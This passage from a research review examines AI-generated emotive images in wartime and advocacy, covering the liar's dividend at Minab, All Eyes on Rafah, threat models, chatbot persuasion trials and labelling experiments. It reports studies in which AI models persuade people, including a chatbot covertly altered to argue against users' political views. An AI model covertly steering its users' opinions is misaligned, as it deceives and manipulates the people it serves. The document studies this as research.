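This can happen even if nobody makes a fake, as long as the viewer knows that somebody could have. The remedy is more evidence from independent sources. In this example, one photograph used to make US responsibility 18 times as likely as the alternative, and now makes it only twice as likely. Four independent pieces of evidence of that strength would together make it 16 times as likely, which nearly restores the original confidence.

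There was such evidence at Minab. *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school* (Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe, 2026) describes open-source research which found that a Tomahawk had hit the area around the school. Samaneh Moafi of the research group Forensic Architecture told Democracy Now! that footage of a second wave of strikes showed the missile's profile, and that only the US had Tomahawks in this war. The US military's internal inquiry also pointed towards US responsibility (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children*).

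Nobody has measured how many people came to doubt the images because the US government raised the possibility of AI, so how much it gained is unknown. AI was one of several excuses. Trump had already blamed Iran in March, and in July he also argued that missiles had been "flying all over the place". Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that the Defense Department had still not accepted responsibility five months after the strike, but governments refused to accept responsibility for such things long before image generators existed. Governments can now claim that almost any picture might be AI-generated, which the US government could hardly have done in 2004 with the photographs from Abu Ghraib.

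Opponents of the Iranian government were the first to call the Minab photograph fake, and whatever they intended, their accusation helped the US. Someone who never lied about a picture can therefore still gain from the "liar's dividend", the benefit of having real evidence dismissed as fake.

### Fakes that discredit real evidence

Fakes can also hurt the cause they appear to support. In January 2026 the Iranian government killed protesters in a crackdown. Evidence was scarce because guards searched phones at checkpoints. Contacts in Shiraz sent the human rights group WITNESS photographs of blood on a pavement, which showed only the ground because raising the phone higher could have drawn attention. In April a pro-Israel commentator, Eyal Yakoby, posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets and said it showed the massacres in Tehran. Fact-checkers showed that it was fake. Alimardani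 and Rigot argue that this gave the government an excuse to dismiss all documentation of the killings. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence that anyone believed the real photographs less.

Some people make fakes so that they will be exposed. In April 2024 somebody used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital, and accounts then circulated the picture as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. The investigator Tal Hagin traced the original photograph, but the altered one kept circulating. *Gaza and the rise of synthetic militarism* (Kuntsman and Stein, 2026) examines such accusations of fakery, which a state's supporters make against its victims.

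Suspicion of AI-generated images can harm real people. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation. They pointed to garbled lettering on his blanket, which is common in AI-generated pictures but also on cheap textiles. Ismail spent hours proving that he was real. The number of donations he lost because of the accusation is unknown.

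Alimardani and Rigot conclude that a fake only has to create "an interval of doubt" and does not have to survive verification. The damage depends on what people have to decide during that interval. A family deciding whether to flee an air strike cannot wait a week for a fact-check, as a donor can. In June 2025, Alimardani and Rigot write, some Iranians assumed that their government was inventing civilian deaths until they saw the consequences of the strikes for themselves. That doubt came largely from decades of official lies, so better AI detection would not have removed it.

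### Invented atrocities

In June 2026 Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation said that Russian propaganda had alleged atrocities by Ukrainian troops in Mariupol and Russia's Kursk region, with only AI-generated photographs as evidence. The Ukrainian news agency UNN carried the statement in *Russia spreads a new fake about "atrocities of the Armed Forces of Ukraine"* (2026), which gives no indication of how many people saw or believed the pictures. The accusation comes from one side in the war, and the Minab case shows why such accusations need independent checking, even when they are likely to be true.

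False war footage does not have to be AI-generated. After the first strikes on Iran, false footage showed huge explosions in Tel Aviv and Iranian missiles hitting US warships. According to Wirtschafter's *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran*, some of it was AI-generated, while some came from other wars and from video games.

Image generators have also tended not to depict atrocities. *Memory of the multitude and representation in AI-generated images of war* (Laba, Roman and Parmelee, 2025) used 23 prompts to produce 200 pictures of the war in Ukraine with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The pictures often left out death, injury and the suffering of children and refugees. This fits Behnke and colleagues' experience with safety filters and, like theirs, may not hold for newer or less restricted models. News organisations also show few casualties. Laba and colleagues cite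 a study of Russian and Ukrainian news sites in which only 1 to 2 percent of the pictures showed wounded or dead people.

### All Eyes on Rafah

The best-known political picture made with AI shows no victims. In February 2024 Zila Abka, a science teacher in Malaysia, used Microsoft's Image Creator to make a picture of a vast camp in which white tents spelled out "All eyes on Rafah", a slogan about the Gazan city where hundreds of thousands of displaced people were sheltering. Abka added a mark saying that AI had made it. In May, after an Israeli strike in Rafah killed dozens of people, a very similar picture without that mark spread across Instagram. Amirul Shah, a Malaysian student, had posted it as a template that other users could easily share. He denies copying Abka's picture. Michigan Public's *'All eyes on Rafah' is the Internet's most viral AI image* (2024) puts the number of shares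 at about 50 million.

The picture was hardly deceptive, even without its label. Its tents spelled out an English slogan, and Shah's version of Rafah had snow-capped mountains, which the real place does not. The picture was a call for attention, and the evidence had to come from other sources. Viewers could feel solidarity or anger without believing that the camp looked like this.

Critics objected that the "All Eyes on Rafah" image was too sanitized. PetaPixel's *New 'All Eyes on Rafah' Image Goes Viral* (2024) reports that Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch asked why people had shared a fake picture more than 40 million times when real ones showed the bloody consequences of the war. Oscar and Fahd (2024), writing for the University of Technology Sydney, asked where performative solidarity ends and moral responsibility begins.

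Platforms restrict gore, which partly answers Brown's question. Shah said that Instagram had removed his graphic pictures of the war. Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford, agreed that the lack of graphic content helped, but he thought the simple slogan, the timing and the celebrities who shared the image mattered more than the use of AI.

Its success attracted imitators. 404 Media's *All Eyes on Rafah's Virality Creates Market for AI Spam About Palestine* found that most Facebook and Instagram search results for the slogan were soon AI-generated, many of them from accounts run only to go viral. These pictures of people and places that did not exist would have made news of Rafah harder to find.

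### Parties and governments

Protesters and parties in Taiwan have used generated pictures as symbols and as insults. *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (2026), a study of posts from the Bluebird protests that began in 2024, describes AI-generated birds, deer and a whale encircling the island. Other generated pictures showed opponents as toads, after the nickname "Pro-Martial Law Toad", which came from a post by the Democratic Progressive Party's group in parliament. Generated symbols circulated widely, but real photographs that referred to Taiwan were most clearly associated with wider sharing. This is evidence against Shah's view that AI pictures spread faster, at least for a protest whose photographs contained little that a platform would remove.

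Governments post AI-generated pictures under their own names. In March 2025 the White House published a cartoon in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, showing a real woman weeping as an immigration officer arrested her. The White House did not hide who made the picture or that it was artificial. Some viewers presumably felt pity and others satisfaction.

Many official uses are less emotive. In September 2026 the Russian embassy in South Africa shared an AI-generated selfie of Vladimir Putin with other BRICS leaders. Euronews' *Russia shares AI-generated Putin selfie* (2026) describes it as part of a growing trend of public figures and institutions sharing such images, which researchers say can undermine public trust. The embassy may have meant only to make Putin look popular, but posting invented scenes makes its real photographs easier to doubt.

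### Birthday wishes for people who do not exist

Many emotive pictures on social media have no political purpose. Content farms publish large amounts of cheap material to earn advertising money, and a picture of a lonely old man with a birthday cake can bring in as many clicks as one of a war. Miskolczi's *The illusion of reality* studied 12 Facebook pages that regularly posted such pictures. The sample, from March and April 2025, contained 146 pictures and 8,922 comments, excluding comments that appeared to come from bots.

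Birthday wishes made up 22 percent of the comments, encouragement 20 percent and religious messages 17 percent, according to Setionago (2026), in *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive*. Many people seemed to think they were addressing a real person. But Miskolczi searched for pages using the words "birthday", "no one" and "wish", which must have increased the share of birthday wishes. The comments also don't show how many people believed the pictures, how many were joking or whether anyone's views changed. Miskolczi's claim that cognitive biases made the pictures more deceptive is an interpretation of the comments, since the study did not test the commenters for bias.

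*Collective blindness as a side effect of good intentions*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, draws from the study the tentative idea that anger and indignation prompt more critical scrutiny than nostalgia and warmth do. If that is right, people will be more suspicious of a fake image of an atrocity than of a fake image of a grandmother. However, Setionago reports that outrage could distract people from visual flaws, so the idea needs to be tested in an experiment.

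These results appear to contradict the East Anglia study. People commenting on the charities' pictures criticised the technology, while people on Facebook left birthday wishes. The charities had labelled most of their pictures and were asking for support, whereas the farms asked for little more than a kind word. The two audiences probably differed as well. Either set of comments alone would give a misleading idea of how the public responds to generated pictures.

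### What shares and views leave out

A count of shares measures how widely a picture spread, not how many people it persuaded. People mostly share political pictures they already agree with, and platforms tend to show them to users who are likely to respond. Suppose 50 million people see a picture and 40 million of them already support its cause. If it wins over 300,000 of the others and puts off 200,000 supporters, support rises by 100,000, or 0.2 percentage points. If it puts off 300,000 supporters instead, support doesn't change, even though the same 50 million people saw the picture.

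Anecdotes about generated pictures have the same weaknesses as stories about famous photographs. Journalists don't write about the pictures that everyone ignored, and nobody can separate a picture's effect from the effect of the news around it.

A platform could measure a picture's effect by hiding it from a random group of users and later surveying both them and users who could see it. Without a platform's help, researchers could use data that was already being collected, as they did with the Swedish Red Cross and the Portuguese survey after Alan Kurdi's death. Shah's Instagram page linked to a charity that was raising money for Palestinians. The charity's daily income before and after the picture spread would be better evidence of an effect on behaviour than 50 million shares, although the strike on Rafah would have brought in donations too.

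## Threat models tested against the evidence

Security engineers use a *threat model* to describe who would cause a harm and how, so that they can check each step. A threat model for persuasive pictures needs an actor, an aim, a route to the audience, a way for the picture to affect people, and a measurable harm. "AI pictures will inflame the war" is too vague to test. A testable version is that a government posts fake pictures of enemy atrocities, its citizens believe them, and those who saw them support retaliation more than those who did not.

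| Threat | Actor and aim | Route | Mechanism | Measurable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False evidence of an atrocity | A state or armed group seeking support for retaliation | Social media, news | Viewers believe in an event that never happened | More support for retaliation among people who saw the picture |
| Emotive advocacy with no false claim | A charity, party or ministry seeking money or votes | Appeals, advertisements | Feeling outweighs accurate facts | Viewers choose a worse policy or programme than the facts alone would lead them to choose |
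| Pictures fitted to each viewer | A campaign that holds personal data | Targeted advertisements | The picture suits the viewer's traits | A larger shift than the best single picture would cause |
| Flooding | Many competing senders, or one that wants to exhaust the public | Feeds, search results | Repetition dulls feeling | A weaker response to the next real appeal |
| Dismissal of real evidence | Someone whom a real picture incriminates | Interviews, posts | Viewers know that the picture could be fake | Less belief in authentic evidence |

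### False evidence of an atrocity

The first steps in this threat model are well supported. People do post pictures of invented atrocities, such as the fake one of blood-soaked streets in Tehran, and most viewers struggle to tell recent generated pictures from photographs. But in Farooq and de Vreese's experiment, emotional pictures were no more likely than others to pass as authentic, so an atrocity picture may be no easier to believe than an unemotional one.

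It is less clear that believing a generated image changes people's attitudes to a war. Most of the damage that manipulated videos did to politicians' ratings faded within a week. When people had also read an article, the choice of photograph hardly affected their support for intervening in the Central African Republic. The claim that a generated image of an atrocity would increase support for retaliation is still an assumption.

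It is unclear whether AI makes the threat worse. Some of the false footage of the war on Iran came from older wars and video games. If an old photograph with a new caption is as persuasive as a generated image, stopping people from generating images of atrocities would do little good.

An experiment could test both assumptions by showing people the same false claim as text alone, with a miscaptioned photograph, or with a generated picture, and telling them the truth at the end. If the generated picture increased belief in the claim but not support for retaliation, that would count against the threat model. If it increased support no more than the miscaptioned photograph did, false evidence would still be dangerous, but AI would add little to the danger.

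An experiment that measures average changes in attitude could not rule out rare acts of violence. Suppose a picture reaches 10 million people and leads one in 100,000 of them to attack a neighbour. That would mean 100 attacks, but a study of 5,000 people would probably not include any attackers, and the average attitude would barely change. Evidence about this danger would have to come from other sources, such as a comparison of police records from places where a fake spread early and places where it arrived late.

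### Emotive advocacy with no false claim

The harm is harder to define when nobody has lied. A picture that persuades people to donate to relief for a real famine does some good, but it does harm if it leads them to choose a programme that feeds 100 people over one that would feed 300 for the same money. A researcher could measure this effect by giving all participants the correct figures and varying only the picture.

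Pictures clearly arouse feeling, and in Bünzli and Eppler's experiments an AI-origin label did not reduce it. The link from feeling to action is much weaker. In *Wildfire imagery reduces risk information-seeking among homeowners as property wildfire risk increases* (2022), US homeowners who saw a burning house reported more negative emotion than those who saw an ordinary landscape, but the same intentions to protect their homes. The researchers also sent homeowners postcards with one kind of picture or the other. The fire picture reduced information-seeking as a property's risk increased, so it was least useful for the people who most needed the information. Most of the wildfire professionals the researchers had surveyed expected negative pictures to be more engaging.

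These were pictures of a threat to the viewer, and a picture of somebody else's suffering may work differently. But in the fundraising experiments, adding a child's photograph made little difference to the average gift. The threat model therefore depends on campaigners finding pictures that work much better than average, perhaps by generating thousands of them. If the best of those pictures did not change people's choice between the two famine programmes, that would be strong evidence against the threat model.

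### Pictures fitted to each viewer

A campaign that knows enough about its audience could show each person a different picture. One donor might see a hungry child, while another, who cares more about justice, might see a militia's warehouse full of grain.

*PVP* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for studying this kind of personalisation. It contains 28,454 pictures, from the image generator DALL·E and from Google searches, that support 596 messages such as "Do not smoke". Each of 2,521 people in Korea rated up to 54 pictures for one message, scoring from 0 to 10 how strongly each picture motivated them to follow the advice. They then answered questionnaires about their personality, values and moral views.

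The researchers used the ratings to train a model that predicts how a particular person will rate a particular picture. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.23 with the real ratings when it knew nothing about the person's psychology, and 0.25 when it knew the person's values. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation that each version explains:

Without values: 0.23² ≈ 5.3 percent

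With values: 0.25² ≈ 6.3 percent

Knowing someone's values therefore explained about another one percent of the variation. Even this gain may not come from the values themselves. The researchers split the data by rating, not by person, so the model had usually trained on other ratings by the people it was tested on. A detailed profile can identify a person, so the model may have learned which people give high ratings.

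The paper also reports a correlation of 0.95 between some personality traits and ratings of one type of picture. That figure presumably describes averages across groups of people, because a trait that predicted individual ratings that well would have made the model far more accurate.

Ratings of the pictures do not measure changes in attitude. People who already followed the advice had the least left to change, yet they rated the pictures higher, at 5.0 on average compared with 4.3 among those who did not. Ratings also varied widely by message. Pictures telling drivers to slow down near pedestrians averaged 8.19, while pictures telling people to do squats averaged 1.70. Raters may have been judging whether the advice was sensible as much as whether the picture moved them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may not fully capture changes in behaviour, and plan to measure behaviour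 for a few topics.

People in the dataset differ in how they rate pictures, and information about their values may predict a little of that difference. The threat model also requires that campaigns can obtain this information about strangers, and that a picture well tailored to the viewer changes more minds than a good general one.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) offers a design for testing whether personalisation makes pictures more persuasive. Participants rated their attitude to a political issue from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI-written message or talking with an AI, and the researchers randomised whether the AI could use participants' personal data. A trial with pictures could randomly show each person a picture fitted to their own profile, one fitted to somebody else's, or the best general picture. If all three changed attitudes equally,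 personalisation would not have made the pictures more persuasive.

### Can a model choose the best picture?

Generating a thousand pictures is cheap, but finding the most persuasive one is not. Suppose that the true effects of 1,000 pictures on an attitude follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, in the usual units. The best of the thousand will typically be about 3.24 standard deviations above average:

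3.24 × 0.02 ≈ 0.065

That would be a useful gain for a campaign that could identify the best picture. But measuring each picture's effect with a standard error of 0.02 would require surveying 2,500 viewers per picture, or 2.5 million in total. Even then, the wrong picture would often score highest by chance, and the expected gain would fall to about 0.05. With 100 viewers per picture, it would be only about 0.01. Clicks are easier to collect than survey answers, but the picture that attracts the most clicks may not change the most minds.

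A model that could judge pictures as people do would remove most of this cost. Park and Kim (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, tested models that interpret both images and text on an easy subset of Kim and colleagues' data. They kept the 562 pictures that all four raters had placed near the same end of the scale, and asked each model which were persuasive.

OpenAI's GPT-5, the most accurate of the four main models, agreed with people about whether a picture was persuasive about 70 percent of the time. The published rates imply that people found 178 of the pictures persuasive and 384 unpersuasive, so a model that called every picture unpersuasive would have agreed with them 68 percent of the time. GPT-5 called 345 pictures persuasive, but people found only 176 of those persuasive. The models tended to call a picture persuasive whenever it contained something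 relevant to the message, even if it did not support the message. Asking them to reason step by step did not reliably help.

GPT-5 rejected 217 pictures, and people had found 215 of those unpersuasive. A campaign could therefore have used it to discard weak pictures but not to pick the best of the rest. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result may be out of date. Even a perfect match with these ratings would not show that a newer model can predict changes in attitude.

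Park and Kim also tested whether 20 psychological traits changed the importance of 11 visual features, such as colour and layout. Of the 220 combinations, one remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. This is only weak evidence against personalisation, because the researchers had kept only pictures that everyone agreed about.

### Flooding and dismissal

There is little evidence that seeing large numbers of pictures causes lasting numbness. Some short-term habituation is likely, but the threat model assumes that weeks of varied pictures would make people care less about a famine. The model would be wrong if people who had seen many emotive images for months responded to a new appeal as strongly as people who had seen few.

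Flooding could also do harm by making real pictures harder to find, even if it dulled no one's feelings. This is easier to test. A researcher could ask people to find a genuine photograph of an event, and record how long they take and how often they choose a fake. If a surge of generated pictures changed neither result, this version of the threat model would fail too.

The evidence for dismissal covers only the early steps, in which people doubt authentic images. People called the real photograph of graves at Minab AI-generated, and quiz players often mistake strange-looking photographs for fakes. These cases do not show how much the accused gains from the doubt. An experiment could measure this by showing everyone the same authentic photograph, followed by a denial that blames AI, an ordinary denial or no comment. If blaming AI protected the accused no better than an ordinary denial, image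 generators would not have made lying more effective.

Doubt can also do harm when nobody is trying to escape blame. Alimardani and Rigot report that during the attacks on Iran in June 2025, AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated alongside real ones. A person who has seen several false alerts may ignore a real one and stay in a building that is about to be hit. Nobody knows how many people stayed for this reason, which is the number needed to measure the harm.

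### Chatbots as a benchmark

Experiments on AI-written text are larger than those on images, and researchers have begun to test whether the text results hold up in ordinary use. The text experiments therefore help show how much an effect measured in a survey can differ from the effect in practice.

In a survey, the effects of AI persuasion can be large. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) covers 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. Some participants discussed a UK policy with an AI model, and others with a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and could win cash prizes. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, the AI models shifted opinion by about 13 percentage points and the debaters by about 8.

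The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters typed 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted well how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

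In a further experiment with real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI model raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers whose company had collected for the charity for years. However, the fundraisers were typing to strangers and may be more persuasive face to face.

Most of these effects did not last. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the models nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

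The messages that change minds may not be the ones that get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade 14,779 UK adults to support one of eight real petitions. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that most increased support for a petition did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for collecting signatures, though all eight worked.

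The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These figures are imprecise because the studies compared so few versions. The first is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the studies did not find a relationship but cannot rule one out. Stronger evidence for the distinction is that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures increased mostly among people who already had.

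### Eight weeks outside the survey

Participants in those experiments were paid to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers gave 3,160 US voters an AI assistant, let them get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned them to different versions for eight more weeks. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others were unmodified. At the end, some users of the unmodified versions had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

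Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a ballot on the same question, these effects would have changed the vote by roughly 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One reason for the difference is that the assistant rarely found an opening. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even after the researchers had added prompts about economic news. But limited reach explains only part of the gap. Being assigned to the covert version raised the share of people who encountered at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. If each of them had responded as people did to the open conversation, the average effect would have been:

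0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18

The observed effect was less than a fifth of that. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills is much weaker than several minutes of argument. People who received more of these remarks did not change their views more, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew.

The covert version also made users somewhat more likely to think that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. Some viewers feel a similar distrust when they suspect that a charity's picture is AI-generated.

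### From chatbots to pictures

The chatbots' advantage over expert humans probably doesn't apply to pictures. It seems to depend on making dozens of claims in one conversation, while a captioned picture might contain one or two. An image generator can produce many pictures quickly, but a viewer scrolling past sees one at a time. So the debating results aren't evidence that a generated picture will be more persuasive than a good photographer's.

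Personalisation may not add much. Velez and colleagues note that research on AI-written messages tailored to the recipient has found modest effects. They also mention an earlier experiment in which almost any message shifted opinion on basic income, but only targeted messages clearly shifted opinion on an immigration policy. Tailoring images to the viewer could likewise matter more on subjects where people disagree about what is morally wrong.

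The distinction between changing minds and prompting action seems to apply to images too. It fits the surge in donations after the photograph of Alan Kurdi was published, and the fundraising experiments in which people gave more without a clear change in attitude. A campaign picture could leave average opinion unchanged and still prompt thousands of supporters to sign a petition.

Pictures have an advantage over chatbots in reach. A chatbot needs a suitable conversation, but a picture can appear beside anything in a feed, take effect in a second and spread further when people share it. The 50 million shares of "All Eyes on Rafah" would be hard for any covert chatbot campaign to match. However, people mostly share political pictures with others who agree with them, so wide reach may do more to prompt action than to change minds.

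Attention is also expensive to buy. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 by traditional campaigning, once the cost of getting people to take part is included. It adds that traditional campaigns are much easier to expand. A similar estimate for pictures would have to include the price of advertising, which could far exceed the few cents it costs to generate a picture. Cheap generation therefore helps most when pictures spread without paid advertising.

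### When suspicion cancels the gain

Reach can also make a picture less useful to its sender, because a wider audience may be more suspicious. A simple calculation can show how. Suppose that a picture raises support for a cause by 0.1 points, on a scale from 1 to 7, among viewers who believe it is a photograph, and lowers support by 0.5 points among those who suspect AI. If *s* is the share of viewers who are suspicious, the gain and the loss cancel when:

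0.1 × (1 − *s*) = 0.5 × *s*

*s* = 0.1 / 0.6 = 1/6

The picture leaves average support unchanged if one viewer in six is suspicious. Support rises by 0.04 points if one in ten is suspicious and falls by 0.08 points if three in ten are.

Now suppose that the sender's million followers are trusting, and only 5 percent of them suspect the picture. Their average support rises by 0.07 points. The picture then spreads to four million strangers, of whom 30 percent are suspicious, and their support falls by 0.08. Across all five million people, the average change is:

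(1 × 0.07 − 4 × 0.08) / 5 = −0.05

The picture helped the cause until it went viral.

The average effect, whether a gain or a loss, is smaller when fewer people look at the picture. If only one person in five looks, the average fall is 0.01 points. The break-even share stays at one in six only if trusting and suspicious people are equally likely to look, and the gain and the loss fade at the same speed.

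| Assumption | Suspicious share at which the picture breaks even |
|---|---|
| Both groups are equally likely to look | 1 in 6 (17%) |
| Suspicious people are half as likely to look | 2 in 7 (29%) |
| Suspicious people are twice as likely to look | 1 in 11 (9%) |
| Four weeks later, if the gain halves every week and the loss every two weeks | 1 in 21 (5%) |
| Four weeks later, if the loss halves every week and the gain every two weeks | 4 in 9 (44%) |

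The last two rows assume that both groups are equally likely to look. The fourth row could describe a charity whose picture people soon forget, though they remember that the charity fakes pictures. Viewers can also become suspicious later. If one in ten viewers doubts the picture at first and a newspaper report makes another one in ten doubt it, an average gain of 0.04 points becomes a loss of 0.02, assuming the new doubters react as the first ones did.

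These inputs are all illustrative. The gain of 0.1 and the loss of 0.5 come from Bünzli and Eppler's third experiment, in which viewers sorted themselves by what they believed about the picture. The gain is small enough to be due to chance, and the suspicious group may have been less willing to make sacrifices from the start. If half of the 0.5-point gap already existed, the true loss is 0.25, and the gain and loss cancel out when two viewers in seven are suspicious. If the true gain is zero, the picture doesn't help even when no viewers are suspicious.

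An experiment would provide better inputs if it gave a random half of viewers a reason to suspect the picture, and asked viewers about their attitudes before asking where they thought the picture came from. It would also need to survey them again weeks later, because nobody yet knows whether the gain or the distrust fades first.

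## Trials of labels, warnings and corrections

The break-even calculations assume that viewers become suspicious of a picture on their own. Platforms and fact-checkers can also make them suspicious by labelling the picture, warning people before they see it or correcting its claim afterwards. Each measure might change where viewers think the picture came from, whether they believe the claim it supports, what they feel, what they think should be done, or whether they share it. A measure that works on one of these outcomes may not work on the others. For example, a label on the picture of the invented famine child could convince every viewer that the child does not exist but leave them just as sad and just as willing to share it.

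Lower belief can also be a harmful result, as when a label makes people doubt a real famine. A trial that uses only false posts cannot detect this harm.

### Labels about origin and labels about harm

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared process labels, which describe how a picture was made (such as "AI-generated"), with harm labels, which warn that it could mislead. In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-generated and misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels in a small banner below the picture. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

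Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" reduced it by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label that identified the picture as AI-generated and warned that it could mislead people had the largest effect, reducing belief by 0.34.

Sharing was harder to change. The plain "AI-generated" label reduced willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and chance could explain both. The other three labels reduced it in the first experiment, but in the second the effects of all the labels were small, and many were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. This is reasonable evidence that an origin label has little effect on sharing, but weaker evidence that a harm label does much better. People also share pictures because they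 are funny or striking, whether or not they believe them.

A Dutch experiment appears to contradict the results on belief. In *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) showed 1,018 people a false post about climate change or immigration, with a picture generated by Grok. Three groups saw a notice that the picture was AI-generated and the claim misleading, and a fourth saw no notice. The notice came from an AI system, from independent fact-checkers or from other users, in what X calls a community note. Average belief in the claim, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.07 without a notice, 2.84 with the AI system's, 2.76 with the fact-checkers' and 2.69 with the community note. The differences among the four groups were not statistically significant, and Weikmann and colleagues conclude that labels are ineffective overall.

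That conclusion is too strong, because the study looks more like a small effect measured imprecisely than like no effect. The three reductions are between 0.12 and 0.19 standard deviations, about what Wittenberg and colleagues found for the plain AI label in a sample several times as large. If the four groups were about equal in size, comparing everyone who saw a notice with everyone who did not gives a reduction of about 0.16, which chance alone would rarely produce. Nobody planned this exact comparison in advance, so it is only suggestive.

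Community notes reliably reduced belief in the posts about immigration, by 0.37 standard deviations. They reduced the picture's credibility most among people with strong anti-immigration views, who might have been expected to resist them. Only about 130 people saw each version of the immigration posts, so this result needs repeating.

### When the claim is true

All the posts in these two studies were false, so any increase in doubt counted as an improvement. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, included true political news as well. Labels made people less likely to think the AI-generated pictures were authentic, as intended. But they also reduced belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. Some participants seem to have taken a label on the picture to mean that the news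 was false too.

Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off more fully in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Half the posts had AI-generated pictures and half had human-made ones, and half of the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels, a second saw labels on every AI-generated picture, and a third saw labels, but some were wrong or missing.

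Without labels, people rejected 82.1 percent of the false claims that came with AI-generated pictures. In the two groups with labels, they rejected 84.9 percent. That is the benefit that lawmakers hope for, but people in those groups also believed more of the false claims that came with human-made pictures. Overall, people believed about 28 percent of false claims with or without labels. Since each kind of picture accounted for half of the false claims, belief in those with human-made pictures must have risen roughly as follows:

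Without labels: (2 × 28) − 17.9 ≈ 38 percent

With labels: (2 × 28) − 15.1 ≈ 41 percent

The labels therefore moved about as many people towards one kind of falsehood as away from the other. Belief in true claims also fell, from 43 to 41 percent, so people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. These changes are small, and the instruction to look for false claims probably made participants more suspicious than they would be at home. But their direction still matters for emotive pictures, because many misleading ones are real photographs with false captions. About three-quarters of the participants who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms, which shows that a measure's popularity is a poor guide to its effects.

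Labels may do worse with science news. The news site The Debrief describes a study in the *Journal of Science Communication* in which an AI label increased the credibility of misinformation and reduced trust in correct information. Perhaps some readers take "AI" as a sign of technical authority when a claim sounds scientific.

### Pictures without a label

No platform can label every AI-generated picture, and people who want to deceive have the most reason to avoid labels. The *implied authenticity effect* is the tendency to assume that unlabelled pictures are real when others are labelled. If the effect is large, labelling an honest charity's illustration could make a propagandist's unlabelled atrocity picture more convincing.

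*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found such an effect, and a German experiment suggests how large it is. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts, six with AI-generated or altered pictures and six with news photographs. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI-generated or altered pictures carried a label. Participants rated whether each event had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

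Labels reduced these ratings by about 0.09 points, or 0.27 standard deviations, for the pictures that carried them. The choice of label, "AI-generated" or "Misleading", made no difference. Ratings of unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019 points, about a fifth as much. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a statistically significant rise of 0.024 points for unlabelled real photographs and a non-significant rise of 0.011 points for unlabelled AI-generated pictures. Part of this side effect may be welcome, since it means more belief in real photographs, but the study was too small to establish that the rise differed between the two kinds of picture.

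Taking the estimates at face value, a platform can work out what share *p* of AI-generated pictures it must label to reduce average belief in them:

*p* × 0.091 = (1 − *p*) × 0.011

*p* = 0.011 / 0.102 ≈ 11 percent

On this estimate, labelling more than about one in nine AI-generated pictures does more good than harm. The calculation assumes that the side effect is the same however many pictures are labelled, though the experiment tested only one proportion, half. It also treats every picture as equally important. If most of the labelled pictures are harmless, such as birthday cakes, and most of the unlabelled ones show invented massacres, labelling far more than one in nine could still do more harm than good.

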